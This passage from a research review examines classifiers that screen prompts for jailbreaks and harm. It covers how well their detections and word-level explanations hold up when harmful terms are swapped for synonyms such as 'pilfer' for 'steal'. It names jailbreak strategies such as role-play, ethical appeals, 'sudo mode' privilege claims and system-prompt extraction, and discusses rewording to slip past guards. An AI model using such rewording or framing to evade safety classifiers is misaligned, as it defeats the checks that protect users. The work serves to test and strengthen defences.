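Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Each time, they removed one jailbreak strategy, rather than one dataset, from the training data and tested on it. The classifier caught 96% of prompts that asked the model to play a character and 92% of those that made an ethical appeal. For three strategies that claim special privileges, such as an unrestricted "sudo mode", it caught between 96% and 100%. It caught an average of 98.3% of prompts from strategies it had trained on.

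These results are good, but they give little information about new harmful words. A strategy changes how a request is framed, and the request itself can use the same harmful words as before. The three privilege strategies are also similar, so the classifier was always trained on two strategies close to the one it was tested on.

The strategy labels are also uncertain. The labelled examples had only 272 strategy labels, ten of them for ethical appeals. Hawkins and colleagues trained further classifiers on these examples to label the remaining jailbreaks, and report only that their accuracy was above 80%, so some jailbreaks that used the held-out strategy probably stayed in the training data under another label.

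Hawkins and colleagues also added copies of prompts to their data, with some words replaced by synonyms. This may make a classifier more robust, but it puts some of those synonyms into the training data, and they don't report separate results for prompts with familiar words and prompts with new ones.

The study's list of keywords typical of jailbreaks describes the prompts and does not explain the classifier. KeyBERT, the tool that produced the list, selects words whose vectors lie close to the vector of the whole prompt. It used a general-purpose embedding model and made no use of the jailbreak classifier's scores. The list shows that jailbreaks often mention OpenAI. To learn whether the classifier relies on that word, somebody would have to delete it from the prompts and score them again.

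*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports another such test, in which its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false alarms. All four families try to make a language model reveal its system prompt, so the attackers' goal was the same in training and testing.

Some attack families contain too little variety to test a change in vocabulary. In one family that *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined, all the prompts make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. Holding out that family would test one request many times, so the researchers combined the attack's template with 850 different requests. They also tested the requests without the final string, which helps separate the effect of the request from that of the attack's form.

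A test that holds out a broader category may also remove the topic from training. When Fomin left out every jailbreak dataset at once, accuracy on jailbreaks was 69.8%, about the same as the 70.8% from leaving them out one at a time. For plain harmful requests, the same change lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 44.6%. With only AdvBench left out, the classifier could still learn from HarmBench, but with both left out it lost its main examples of such requests. Leaving out both is closer to the passport-forging case, where the harm itself is new, than to replacing "steal" with "pilfer".

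### Holding out expressions

Hate-speech research has come closer to testing harmful vocabulary directly. PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 English posts, marks which words name the target of a post and which express a threat, an insult or a dehumanising comparison. Researchers can therefore control which expressions appear in a model's training data. Calabrese and colleagues used PLEAD to build U-PLEAD, the set of rebalanced synthetic posts described earlier, and a benchmark called TARGET.

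As reported earlier, a model trained on PLEAD to find threats scored 73.8 on PLEAD but only 56.6 on U-PLEAD. New vocabulary did not cause this drop, because every threat in the U-PLEAD test also occurred in the training data. Most of the errors were familiar threats that the model missed in unfamiliar contexts. For example, it recognised "should be shot" in a post about one group but missed it in a post about another. The "pilfer" prompt is the reverse case, with a new word in a familiar context.

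TARGET, which includes new expressions, has eight tests of about 1,000 synthetic posts each. One test combines unseen targets with familiar expressions, another combines familiar targets with unseen expressions, and a third uses unseen targets and expressions. In a fourth, the targets and expressions are familiar, but the writer rejects the hateful opinion in unseen words. The other four repeat this pattern with hateful organisations or figures as targets and statements of support for hate crimes as expressions.

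Calabrese and colleagues tested two language models, Gemma and LLaMA, scoring both the category they gave each post and the words they marked as the reason. Across all eight tests, models trained only on PLEAD scored 46 to 47 out of 100 for the category. Replacing three quarters of the training posts with U-PLEAD raised this to between 49 and 50. The score for marking the right words rose much more, from about 23 to 45. A model can evidently get much better at marking the right words while its decisions improve only a little, so a developer has to measure both.

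In TARGET, "unseen" expressions are those absent from U-PLEAD. They come from PLEAD, so if a model was trained on PLEAD, its training data may already have included them. Models trained only on U-PLEAD therefore give the clearest test. The table shows results for Gemma trained this way, when it marked words as well as choosing a category.

| Unseen in training | Score for the category | Score for the marked words |
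|---|---|---|
| Targets | 55.1 | 53.2 |
| Expressions | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| Both | 54.0 | 49.7 |

Unseen expressions were about as hard as unseen targets, and combining the two mainly affected the marked words. How much harder an unseen expression makes the task is unknown, because no test contains similar posts in which everything is familiar. The test with familiar targets and expressions adds unseen words of rejection, and all its posts are harmless.

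How Calabrese and colleagues chose the unseen expressions matters even more for "pilfer". They grouped expressions by meaning, so that "burned" and "burn to the ground" belong together, and took the unseen ones from groups that U-PLEAD doesn't use. An unseen expression in TARGET therefore usually expresses a new idea. "Pilfer" is a new word, but it would probably be grouped with "steal" and count as seen because the two words share a meaning.

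The labels also contain many errors. An expert checked 100 posts from each test and found that 76.25% had the right category and 69.5% had a fully correct annotation. Even a perfect model would lose points where the labels are wrong. Label errors alone can't account for scores near 50, but they could easily account for differences of a point or two between tests.

### Changing only the harmful term

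A test of new vocabulary needs pairs of prompts in which a word changes but the intent stays the same. Guard developers already write matched pairs, but they usually vary the intent instead. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that keep the topic and vocabulary, which teaches a classifier that "steal" can occur in an innocent question.

*Guarding the Meaning* changes the wording of texts while keeping their meaning. A language model paraphrased each text, then removed the paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. A text counted as flipped if at least one remaining paraphrase got a different label from the original. Among texts the guards had confidently scored as unsafe, 36% to 75% flipped, depending on the guard, compared with fewer than 1% of those confidently scored as safe.

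Counting a text as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label exaggerates the effect of a single rewording, because the count rises with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of texts would count as flipped. For substitute words, it is clearer to make one replacement per prompt and count the prompts that are no longer flagged.

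A test built for the question could start from sets of four prompts such as this one.

| | Familiar term | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How can I steal my flatmate's passwords? | How can I pilfer my flatmate's passwords? |
| Harmless | How do I stop people stealing my passwords? | How do I stop people pilfering my passwords? |

Without the harmless prompts, a classifier that flagged every mention of passwords would get a perfect score. The developer should search the training data for every form of the substitute, including "pilfered" and "pilfering", and for any copies made by synonym replacement. People who haven't seen the scores should then confirm that the substitution doesn't change the harm. "Pilfer", for instance, suggests a smaller theft than "steal", and a classifier that lowers its score slightly for that reason isn't making a mistake.

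"Pilfer" is also a rarer word than "steal", so it might be harder for any classifier. A developer who can retrain the classifier can control for this by training two versions on the same prompts, except that one training set has "pilfer" wherever the other has "steal". Each word is then missing from one version's training data. If both versions do worse on the word they weren't trained on, the likely cause is its absence from training rather than the general difficulty of "pilfer".

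### Pretraining, attributions and controls

The developer should also report results for long-established words and recent slang separately. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* confirmed that familiarity from pretraining can inflate results.

Replacing the harmful word with an invented one gives a baseline. "Bahufowu" has no meaning, so the score for "How can I bahufowu my flatmate's passwords?" comes almost entirely from the rest of the prompt, though the word's fragments may have an accidental effect. Suppose this prompt scores 0.72 and the "pilfer" prompt scores 0.80. "Pilfer" then added only 0.08, and the classifier would have flagged the request without recognising the word.

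Next, the developer computes attributions for both prompts. Both sets should explain the "unsafe" score, even when a prompt passes, so that their signs are comparable. As in the earlier comparison, the developer repeats the run on the unchanged prompt to measure the method's noise, and matches "pilfer" with "steal" by position.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, show how much the measured similarity of two explanations can depend on the treatment of synonyms. They replaced "vomit" with "puked" in a description of symptoms, and each word ranked third in LIME's explanation of the text containing it. Ordinary Jaccard similarity, which treats "vomit" as lost and "puked" as new, gave the two explanations a similarity of 0.72. A version that gives credit for synonyms gave 0.90.

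The choice of measure also changed the overall conclusion. Burger and colleagues searched for word swaps that would lower the similarity of two explanations to 50%. With ordinary Jaccard similarity, they succeeded for 88% of texts in one dataset and 98% in another. With a measure that gave credit for synonyms, they succeeded for 0% and 2%.

The test also has to compare the explanation for each prompt with the explanation for its own rewording. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP scores for film reviews before and after rewording them. Their measure averages the similarity of explanations over pairs of reviews with the same label, once for the originals and once for the reworded versions. In principle, rewording could change every explanation in the same way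 without changing the average.

A useful control replaces "steal" with a random verb, as in "How can I remember my flatmate's passwords?" If the classifier still flags the prompt and the attribution still ranks the verb highly, then a high rank for "pilfer" doesn't show that the classifier detected a word for theft. The probes that flagged "How to make a bread" would probably fail this check.

The other control replaces a word that has little influence, for example by changing "flatmate's" to "roommate's", to show how much any small edit changes the score and the explanation. *Which Words a Model Fears* includes this kind of control, though it studies refusals by chat models rather than prompt classifiers.

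### Four possible outcomes

For each harmful pair, the developer records whether the classifier still flags the prompt with the substitute and whether the substitute ranks highly in the new explanation. The developer should define "highly" in advance, perhaps as having one of the two largest positive scores, and should count only pairs whose familiar version the classifier flags. Here are invented results for 200 such pairs.

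| | Substitute ranks highly | Substitute doesn't rank highly |
|---|---|---|
| Still flagged | 110 | 50 |
| No longer flagged | 15 | 25 |

In the 110 pairs at the top left, the classifier reacts to "pilfer" much as it did to "steal", so the broad reading of the original highlight seems to hold. The developer should still delete "pilfer" and check that the score falls, because an attribution method can highlight the right word by accident. The random-verb control should also give a clearly different result.

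The 50 pairs at the top right are easy to mistake for successes because the classifier flagged the prompt, but the explanation attributes the flag to "passwords" or some other word rather than "pilfer". If deleting "pilfer" hardly changes the score, the explanation is accurate. In that case, the classifier may stop flagging the request once a user rephrases the rest of it, and it may also flag the harmless prompts in the same set. If deleting "pilfer" lowers the score sharply, the attribution method is probably at fault, perhaps because it split the word's score among fragments.

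In the 15 pairs at the bottom left, the word pushed the score towards "unsafe" but not past the threshold. In the toy model, for example, "swipe" contributed 1.8 where the threshold was 2. A lower threshold might catch these prompts, and the harmless pairs would show how many false alarms it would cause. But a high rank alone doesn't prove that the classifier recognised the harm, because the top word in a prompt that scores 0.04 may have contributed almost nothing.

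In the 25 pairs at the bottom right, the classifier seems to barely respond to the substitute. The new explanation may be accurate, but no reviewer will see it because the prompt never enters the queue. The obvious remedy is to add harmful and harmless training examples that contain the substitute.

Although 80% of prompts kept their flags, only 55% kept both the flag and a high rank for the harmful word. Reporting only the first figure would hide this difference.

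### How many pairs are enough

With 200 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error around 80% is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. Results for small groups are much less certain. Of the 40 prompts that lost their flags, 15 (38%) gave the substitute a high rank, and that figure has a margin of about 15 points.

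Pairs that share a substitute aren't independent, because a classifier that misses "pilfer" in one prompt is likely to miss it in others. Suppose the 200 pairs consist of 20 substitutes in ten prompts each, and results for the same substitute have a correlation of 0.3. The margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9, to nearly 11 points. Using 40 substitutes in five prompts each would give a more precise estimate from the same number of pairs.

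The developer can compare the substitute with the control more precisely by doing it prompt by prompt. If 40 of the 200 prompts lose their flags with the substitute, and ten lose them when "flatmate's" becomes "roommate's", including six of the 40, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.7 points. Most of the lost flags would then be due to the new harmful word rather than to editing itself.

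These tests require little computing. A seven-word prompt has only 128 combinations of present and missing words, and an eight-word prompt has 256, so a developer can score every combination for the four prompts and two controls in a set instead of running LIME repeatedly. For 200 sets like the example, that takes roughly 205,000 short queries. Paying people to write the prompts and check their meanings will probably cost more than the computing.

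### What existing studies leave out

Fomin and Hawkins et al. both measure detection on new material, but neither study changes only the harmful word in a prompt. Fomin explains individual decisions using the model's internal features rather than words. Calabrese et al. come closest to testing explanations on unseen expressions, but their models learned to mark words from annotated examples, and the tests compare those marks with annotations, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness. *Guarding the Meaning* includes reworded texts but no attributions.

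The studies of reviews and news that compare attributions before and after word swaps keep only the swaps that leave the decision unchanged, so they could fill in only the top row of the four-outcome table. Some, as noted earlier, also never replace the highest-ranked words.

These studies also don't test reviewers, so even complete results for 200 pairs wouldn't show whether a person who saw "steal" highlighted could predict what the classifier does with "pilfer". To test this, the developer could adapt Hase and Bansal's experiment to these prompts, using about as many that keep their flags as lose them. Without that balance, a reviewer who always answered "flagged" would be right 80% of the time.

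## Whether fresh explanations stay accurate on unfamiliar prompts

When the classifier flags the "pilfer" prompt, the reviewer gets a new highlight. Developers usually check whether the highlight is accurate by running the classifier on the highlighted words alone and on the prompt without them. If the classifier relied on those words, they should score high on their own, and the prompt's score should drop when they are removed.

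### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers call the first property sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. Let *p*(*x*) be the score of prompt *x* for the label that the classifier chose, *p*(*R*) the score of the highlighted words *R* alone, and *p*(*x*∖*R*) the score of the prompt without them. Then

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R*))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*R*))

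Higher is better for both. Some papers, including *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), define sufficiency so that lower is better.

A classifier may give a fairly high score to an empty prompt, which would distort both measures. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, therefore rescale them using *p*(0), the score for an input of zeros. As long as none of the differences is negative, their formulas simplify to

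normalised sufficiency = [*p*(*R*) − *p*(0)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(0)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*R*)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(0)]

Both measures are divided by how far the whole prompt raises the classifier's score above its score for an empty prompt. Normalised sufficiency is the share of this rise that the highlighted words produce by themselves, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when they are removed.

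Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the "pilfer" prompt scores 0.80 and the highlight marks "pilfer" and "passwords". Those two words alone score 0.70, the rest of the prompt scores 0.30, and an empty prompt scores 0.10. Normalised sufficiency is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ widely when words interact. The three two-word classifiers from earlier had identical Shapley values, but they score differently when only "pilfer" is highlighted. Sufficiency is 0.25 and comprehensiveness is 0.88 for the classifier that needs both words. These values are swapped for the classifier that needs only one of the two words, and both are 0.56 for the one that adds the words up. A developer can therefore tell the classifiers apart by computing both measures, but with only one measure, they could call the same highlight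 good or bad depending on which they used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that such measures can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

The length of the highlight also matters, because a highlight that covers the whole prompt scores a perfect 1 on both measures. Chrysostomou and Aletras average the scores for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. This works for long reviews, but 10% of a seven-word prompt is less than one word, so testing the top one, two and three words makes more sense for short prompts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the label changes instead of measuring the change in score. That is closer to what an operator cares about, but a fall from 0.93 to 0.55 isn't counted if the threshold is 0.5.

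Like LIME, both measures have the problem of relying on the classifier's scores for texts with missing words, which differ from the inputs it normally receives. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead tests attributions with altered texts that resemble those normal inputs. Most studies of unfamiliar text still remove words.

### Higher scores on unfamiliar text

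Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful on text unlike the training data. They fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier on each of six collections of reviews: film-review sentences, full film reviews, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own collection and on two others, for a total of 12 out-of-domain tests. They computed explanations with five attribution methods and highlighted words at random as a baseline.

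The table gives normalised comprehensiveness for two of the six classifiers. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to account for how much the weight affects the output.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random words | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | Film-review sentences | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | Full film reviews | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
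| Instruments | Instruments | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Instruments | Digital music | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Instruments | Pantry goods | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

For the Yelp classifier, every method's score rises on unfamiliar text, including the score for random highlighting. Across all 12 out-of-domain tests, comprehensiveness was higher than on the classifier's own collection in eight tests for integrated gradients and in ten for random highlighting. Random words can't have become a better explanation, so the classifier's predictions must have become easier to change by removing words. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases misleading and recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random highlighting.

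Part of the increase may come from how comprehensiveness is calculated. The drop in score after removing words is divided by the difference between the full prompt's score and an empty prompt's score. If an empty prompt scores 0.10 and removing the words lowers the score by 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.29 for a familiar prompt that scores 0.80 and 0.50 for an unfamiliar prompt that scores 0.50.

A fairer comparison subtracts the random score. Averaged over all the tests, scaled attention beat random highlighting by 0.21 on familiar text and 0.23 on unfamiliar text, while integrated gradients beat it by 0.05 and 0.04. The sufficiency results were similar, with scaled attention ahead by 0.18 on both kinds of text and integrated gradients by 0.03 and 0.02. After subtracting the random score, explanations were about as faithful on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. However, integrated gradients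 were barely better than random on either, and the study did not include LIME or SHAP.

Whether this carries over to harmful vocabulary is less clear. Words such as "good" and "terrible" express an opinion about a film as well as about a guitar, so many of the words that decide the label stay the same when the subject changes. Four example texts in the study suggest what happens when those words change too. In "Work great and sound good", classifiers trained on reviews of instruments or digital music gave most weight to "sound good". The classifier trained on reviews of pantry goods, which rarely discuss sound, focused on "Work great". In a review that called something delicious, the pantry classifier focused on "delicious", while the two music classifiers focused on "good" and "would recommend".

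Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that out-of-domain highlights consist mostly of terms found in the training domain. Four examples are weak evidence for this, but the conclusion fits the earlier case where an accurate highlight on the "pilfer" prompt falls on "passwords".

Giving a classifier only the highlighted words makes the highlight more trustworthy. One model selects words, and a second model, trained only on selected words, assigns the label. For full film reviews, a classifier given only the 2% of tokens ranked highest by scaled attention had an F1 score of 87.9, compared with 91.1 for one given the full text. Results varied on unfamiliar text. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained this kind of model on Yelp reviews and tested it on film-review sentences, it scored 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the ordinary classifier. In a prompt guard, the reviewer would know that the second model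 had used only the highlighted words, but if the first model didn't select "pilfer", the second couldn't use it to assign the label.

### Training the classifier for better highlights

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, tried to make highlights more faithful by changing the classifier rather than the attribution methods. Their training procedure, REGEX (unrelated to the REX rules described earlier), has two parts. The first penalises the classifier if small changes to the word vectors change its output a lot. The second uses integrated gradients to find the least important words in each training text, masks them, and trains the attention weights to match the integrated gradients. This roughly doubles the training time.

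Li and colleagues used the same six collections and almost the same measures, and report more faithful explanations in all settings. Some gains are large. For the Yelp classifier on full film reviews, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rose from 0.34 to 0.74, while that of random highlighting fell from 0.19 to 0.13.

But other gains mostly disappear when compared with the random baseline. For the instruments classifier on its own collection, REGEX raised the sufficiency of integrated gradients from 0.17 to 0.58. It also raised the sufficiency of random highlighting from 0.16 to 0.52, so the advantage over random words grew only from 0.01 to 0.06. This is probably because REGEX trains the classifier on partly masked texts, which makes it more confident about fragments whatever words they contain. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell in this case, from 0.29 to 0.19.

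Li and colleagues also write that scores were higher on familiar text than on unfamiliar text, except for Yelp, but their results include other exceptions. For example, with REGEX and scaled attention, the classifier trained on film-review sentences had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 on such sentences and 0.75 on full reviews.

They also trained several copies of the same classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed. Two ordinary copies shared roughly half of the words in their top quarter, and two REGEX copies roughly 60% to 70%. The copies may actually rely on different words, so this doesn't prove that any highlights were wrong. But a reviewer who has learned what the highlights usually look like may have to learn again after the developer retrains the classifier, even on the same prompts.

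### A guardrail that labels harmful words

None of these classifiers screened prompts. The most direct evidence on prompts comes from Islam and Surdeanu's "lightweight explainable guardrail" (LEG), in which a trained head produces the highlights.

A transformer, DeBERTa-v3, turns the prompt into one vector **h**ᵢ for each token. The prompt head combines these vectors into a weighted average and labels the whole prompt:

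**v** = Σᵢ αᵢ**h**ᵢ, prompt label = softmax(*W*ₚ**v** + *b*ₚ)

The word head labels each token separately:

word label = softmax(*W*ₜ**h**ᵢ + *b*ₜ)

The weights αᵢ are learned and add up to 1. Softmax turns two numbers into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Because both heads use the same vectors, what the network learns about words can help it classify prompts, and vice versa. But the heads have separate parameters and neither receives the other's output, so the word head could confidently label "pilfer" unsafe even if the prompt head gave that token almost no weight.

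Existing datasets label only whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini mark the harmful words needed to train the word head. Language models' answers tend to follow assumptions built into the question, so the researchers asked about each prompt twice, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They kept a word only if the model marked it in both answers and labeled the prompt correctly both times, which required contradicting one of the questions.

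For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the first answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the second listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The final labels were "hack" and "steal personal data". This procedure produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, two collections of safe and unsafe prompts, and for 86% of those in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Prompts without word labels trained only the prompt head.

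GPT-4o-mini can presumably interpret "pilfer", so it would probably mark the word, and LEG could learn from that label if the training prompts contained the word. But GPT-4o-mini might not detect the harm in a prompt that uses new slang. At least one of the two answers would then be wrong, and the prompt would get no word labels. The prompts with the least familiar wording are therefore probably the most likely to lack word labels.

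### A loss based on word counts

LEG's training loss also uses how often each word occurs in safe and unsafe contexts. For a word with counts *c*_safe and *c*_unsafe, Islam and Surdeanu compute

δ = |*c*_safe − *c*_unsafe| / (*c*_safe + *c*_unsafe + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the word's label in the current prompt differs from its most common use, they set δ to zero. They then multiply the word's ordinary loss by

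1 + δ(1 − *p*)^γ

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and γ controls how quickly the extra penalty fades as *p* rises.

Suppose "steal" occurs 95 times in unsafe contexts and five times in safe ones, so δ is 0.9. If LEG gives the correct label "unsafe" a probability of only 0.3, and γ is 2, the loss is multiplied by 1.44. If LEG gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the multiplier is practically 1. In "How do I stop people stealing my passwords?", the correct label for "stealing" is presumably "safe", so δ is zero and there is no extra penalty.

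The term therefore penalises mistakes on a trigger word more heavily when the word has its usual harmful meaning than when it is harmless. This could make LEG more dependent on such words, although the large version wrongly flagged only 1.6% to 22% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming in the XSTest test set, depending on its training data. The term has no direct effect on "pilfer", which never appears in the training data and so has no counts.

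The term seems to matter little in practice. When Islam and Surdeanu removed it, scores fell in 22 of 36 comparisons, not many more than the 18 expected by chance. In out-of-domain tests, they fell in 17 of 24, a larger share, but most of the differences were smaller than two points and many of the comparisons came from the same trained models.

### Word labels on new collections

Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG on each of the three collections and tested it on all three. The table shows F1 scores for the words labelled unsafe, using the largest version (304 million parameters). The word-only model has the same encoder and word head as LEG but no prompt head. LIME and SHAP explained a separate prompt classifier built on the same encoder.

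| Trained on | Source of the highlight | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | LEG | 79.6 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| AEGIS2.0 | Word-only model | 69.5 | 62.0 | 57.2 |
| AEGIS2.0 | SHAP | 45.9 | 32.2 | 20.9 |
| AEGIS2.0 | LIME | 31.7 | 22.9 | 9.4 |
| WildGuardMix | LEG | 76.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| WildGuardMix | Word-only model | 70.9 | 70.4 | 55.5 |
| ToxicChat | LEG | 52.8 | 38.1 | 66.0 |
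| ToxicChat | Word-only model | 52.0 | 47.9 | 45.5 |

The collections aren't equally hard, so comparing scores within a column is better than reading along the first row, where LEG seems to lose 13 to 16 points on unfamiliar prompts. On ToxicChat, LEG trained on AEGIS2.0 scored only three points below LEG trained on ToxicChat itself. On WildGuardMix, the corresponding gap was nine points. By this comparison, the highlights of a model trained on AEGIS2.0 or WildGuardMix carried over to new collections rather well.

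Training on ToxicChat gave much worse results. LEG then scored 38.1 on WildGuardMix, almost ten points below the word-only model, although Islam and Surdeanu write that LEG consistently outperforms all the baselines across the three datasets. The smallest version, with 22 million parameters, scored 23.4, below SHAP's 30.6. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, so the model probably saw too few harmful words to learn which ones to mark in other datasets.

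The large gap between LEG and the attribution methods is weak evidence about faithfulness. The scores measure agreement with labels, and Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG on labels of the same kind. For LIME and SHAP, only a cutoff was adjusted to fit such labels. If the classifier reacts to "How can I", as the probes in an earlier experiment did, an accurate LIME explanation will highlight those words and score lower as a result. SHAP could describe its classifier more accurately than LEG describes its own and still score 34 points lower on AEGIS2.0.

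### How good the reference labels are

To check GPT-4o-mini's labels, Islam and Surdeanu had one expert mark unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.54 for AEGIS2.0, 0.55 for WildGuardMix and 0.44 for ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about where a phrase begins and ends. GPT-4o-mini tended to mark single words such as "kill", while the expert marked longer phrases.

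LEG also scored lower against the expert's labels. The large version scored 66.1 on the AEGIS2.0 sample, 58.4 on WildGuardMix and 50.4 on ToxicChat, compared with 53.3, 54.9 and 51.0 for GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu infer that GPT-4o-mini's performance doesn't limit LEG's. But GPT-4o-mini answered only one question about each prompt here, while LEG's training labels came from the two-question procedure, which filters out many errors. The result therefore doesn't show that LEG is more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Small differences between the models are also very uncertain, because there was one annotator and only 50 prompts per collection.

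*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of reference labels, with harmful phrases marked in 6,011 prompts, partly by people and partly by a language model whose work people then corrected. Given a few examples, GPT-4o-mini found the marked phrases with an F1 score of 0.63, while the best model trained on the dataset scored 0.84. Much of this gap came from harmless phrases that look alarming, which the models also had to mark. The scores rose to 0.79 and 0.88 when leaving those phrases unmarked counted as correct. Labeling conventions also affect the scores, because the annotation guidelines call for marking "steal from a church" where GPT-4o-mini might mark only "steal".

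Piano and colleagues also tested their models on HateXplain, a collection of hate speech. Under a strict matching rule, two small phrase-labelling models found 38% and 39% of the marked passages, compared with 73% and 72% on prompts from their own dataset. Under a lenient rule that counted any reasonable overlap as a match, they found about two thirds. A much larger language model trained on the same data found 70% under the strict rule and 95% under the lenient one. Some of the small models' errors therefore came from marking phrases of the wrong length, but they also missed many passages that the large model found. LEG is also small, so its highlights might be similarly less accurate on a new kind of text.

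In research on toxic comments, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) found in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* that fine-tuned language models were best at marking toxic words in familiar text, but ready-made word lists did better on text from a different source. Methods that extract words from a classifier's decision tended to miss toxic words. Islam and Surdeanu did not compare LEG with a word list. Comparing it with a long list of harmful words would show how much of LEG's score requires no understanding of context, although a list would catch "pilfer" only if somebody had included it.

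Better agreement with people doesn't establish faithfulness. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) masked words that people had marked and words that language models had named as their own reasons. In some cases, masking the models' words affected the decision more than masking the people's. Piano and colleagues report a "faithfulness" rating of 2.89 out of 3 for their best model, but seven people gave that rating by judging whether the marked phrases justified the label, which this report calls plausibility.

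### Masking the highlighted words

Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG's highlights on the classifier itself. From the words LEG labelled unsafe, they masked the one, two or three it was most confident about, then had LEG classify the prompts again. This is close to comprehensiveness, but it measures the fall in the F1 score for a whole test set rather than the fall in each prompt's score. The table shows results for the largest version of LEG.

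| Trained on | Tested on | Full prompt | Top word masked | Top three masked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 78.7 | 72.4 | 61.9 | 16.8 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 77.7 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 47.1 | 34.5 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 56.8 | 22.9 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 63.8 | 52.3 | 33.7 | 30.1 |

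Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful. The first row suggests that the prompt head did depend on the highlighted words, or on words closely connected with them. The third row is much less convincing. LEG classified WildGuardMix prompts nearly as well with their three most suspicious words masked, so the rest of the prompt must have contained enough evidence. These prompts may be longer, or may state the harm several times. A reviewer who sees three highlighted words in such a prompt shouldn't assume that LEG would have classified it as safe without them.

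The last row shows the same puzzle that Chrysostomou and Aletras found in reviews. LEG trained on ToxicChat had by far the worst word labels on WildGuardMix, yet masking its top three words did about three times as much damage as masking the top three from the model trained on WildGuardMix. The ToxicChat-trained model may have relied on those words, even though GPT-4o-mini would not have marked them. Or its decisions on unfamiliar prompts may have been so fragile that masking any three words would have changed many of them.

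Islam and Surdeanu did not mask three random words for comparison. If random masking lowered the score by 25 points, the fall of 30 would mean little, but if it lowered the score by two, the highlights would look much more accurate. They also did not mask the words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest in their own classifier, which would have let them compare faithfulness rather than agreement with labels. The order of masking is also informative. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, masking the words that a model had named did less damage in random order than in the model's own order of importance.

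Even with a random baseline, masking would not show whether a classifier responds to a prompt's meaning or only to particular words. Masking "steal" and "passwords" leaves "How can I [mask] my flatmate's [mask]?", which is no longer a request for help with theft, so both kinds of classifier would stop flagging it. The test can show that the highlighted words mattered, but telling the two classifiers apart requires a replacement that keeps the harm, such as "pilfer" for "steal".

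### Low overlap and held-out topics

To show that their out-of-domain tests were demanding, Islam and Surdeanu compared test prompts with training prompts using the Jaccard measure described earlier, leaving out very common words. For a model trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on WildGuardMix, 93% of test prompts had a similarity below 0.3. With the datasets swapped, only 58% did, and 10.2% had a similarity of at least 0.9, making them near-copies of training prompts. This overlap probably helped LEG reach 76.9 on AEGIS2.0's word labels after training on WildGuardMix.

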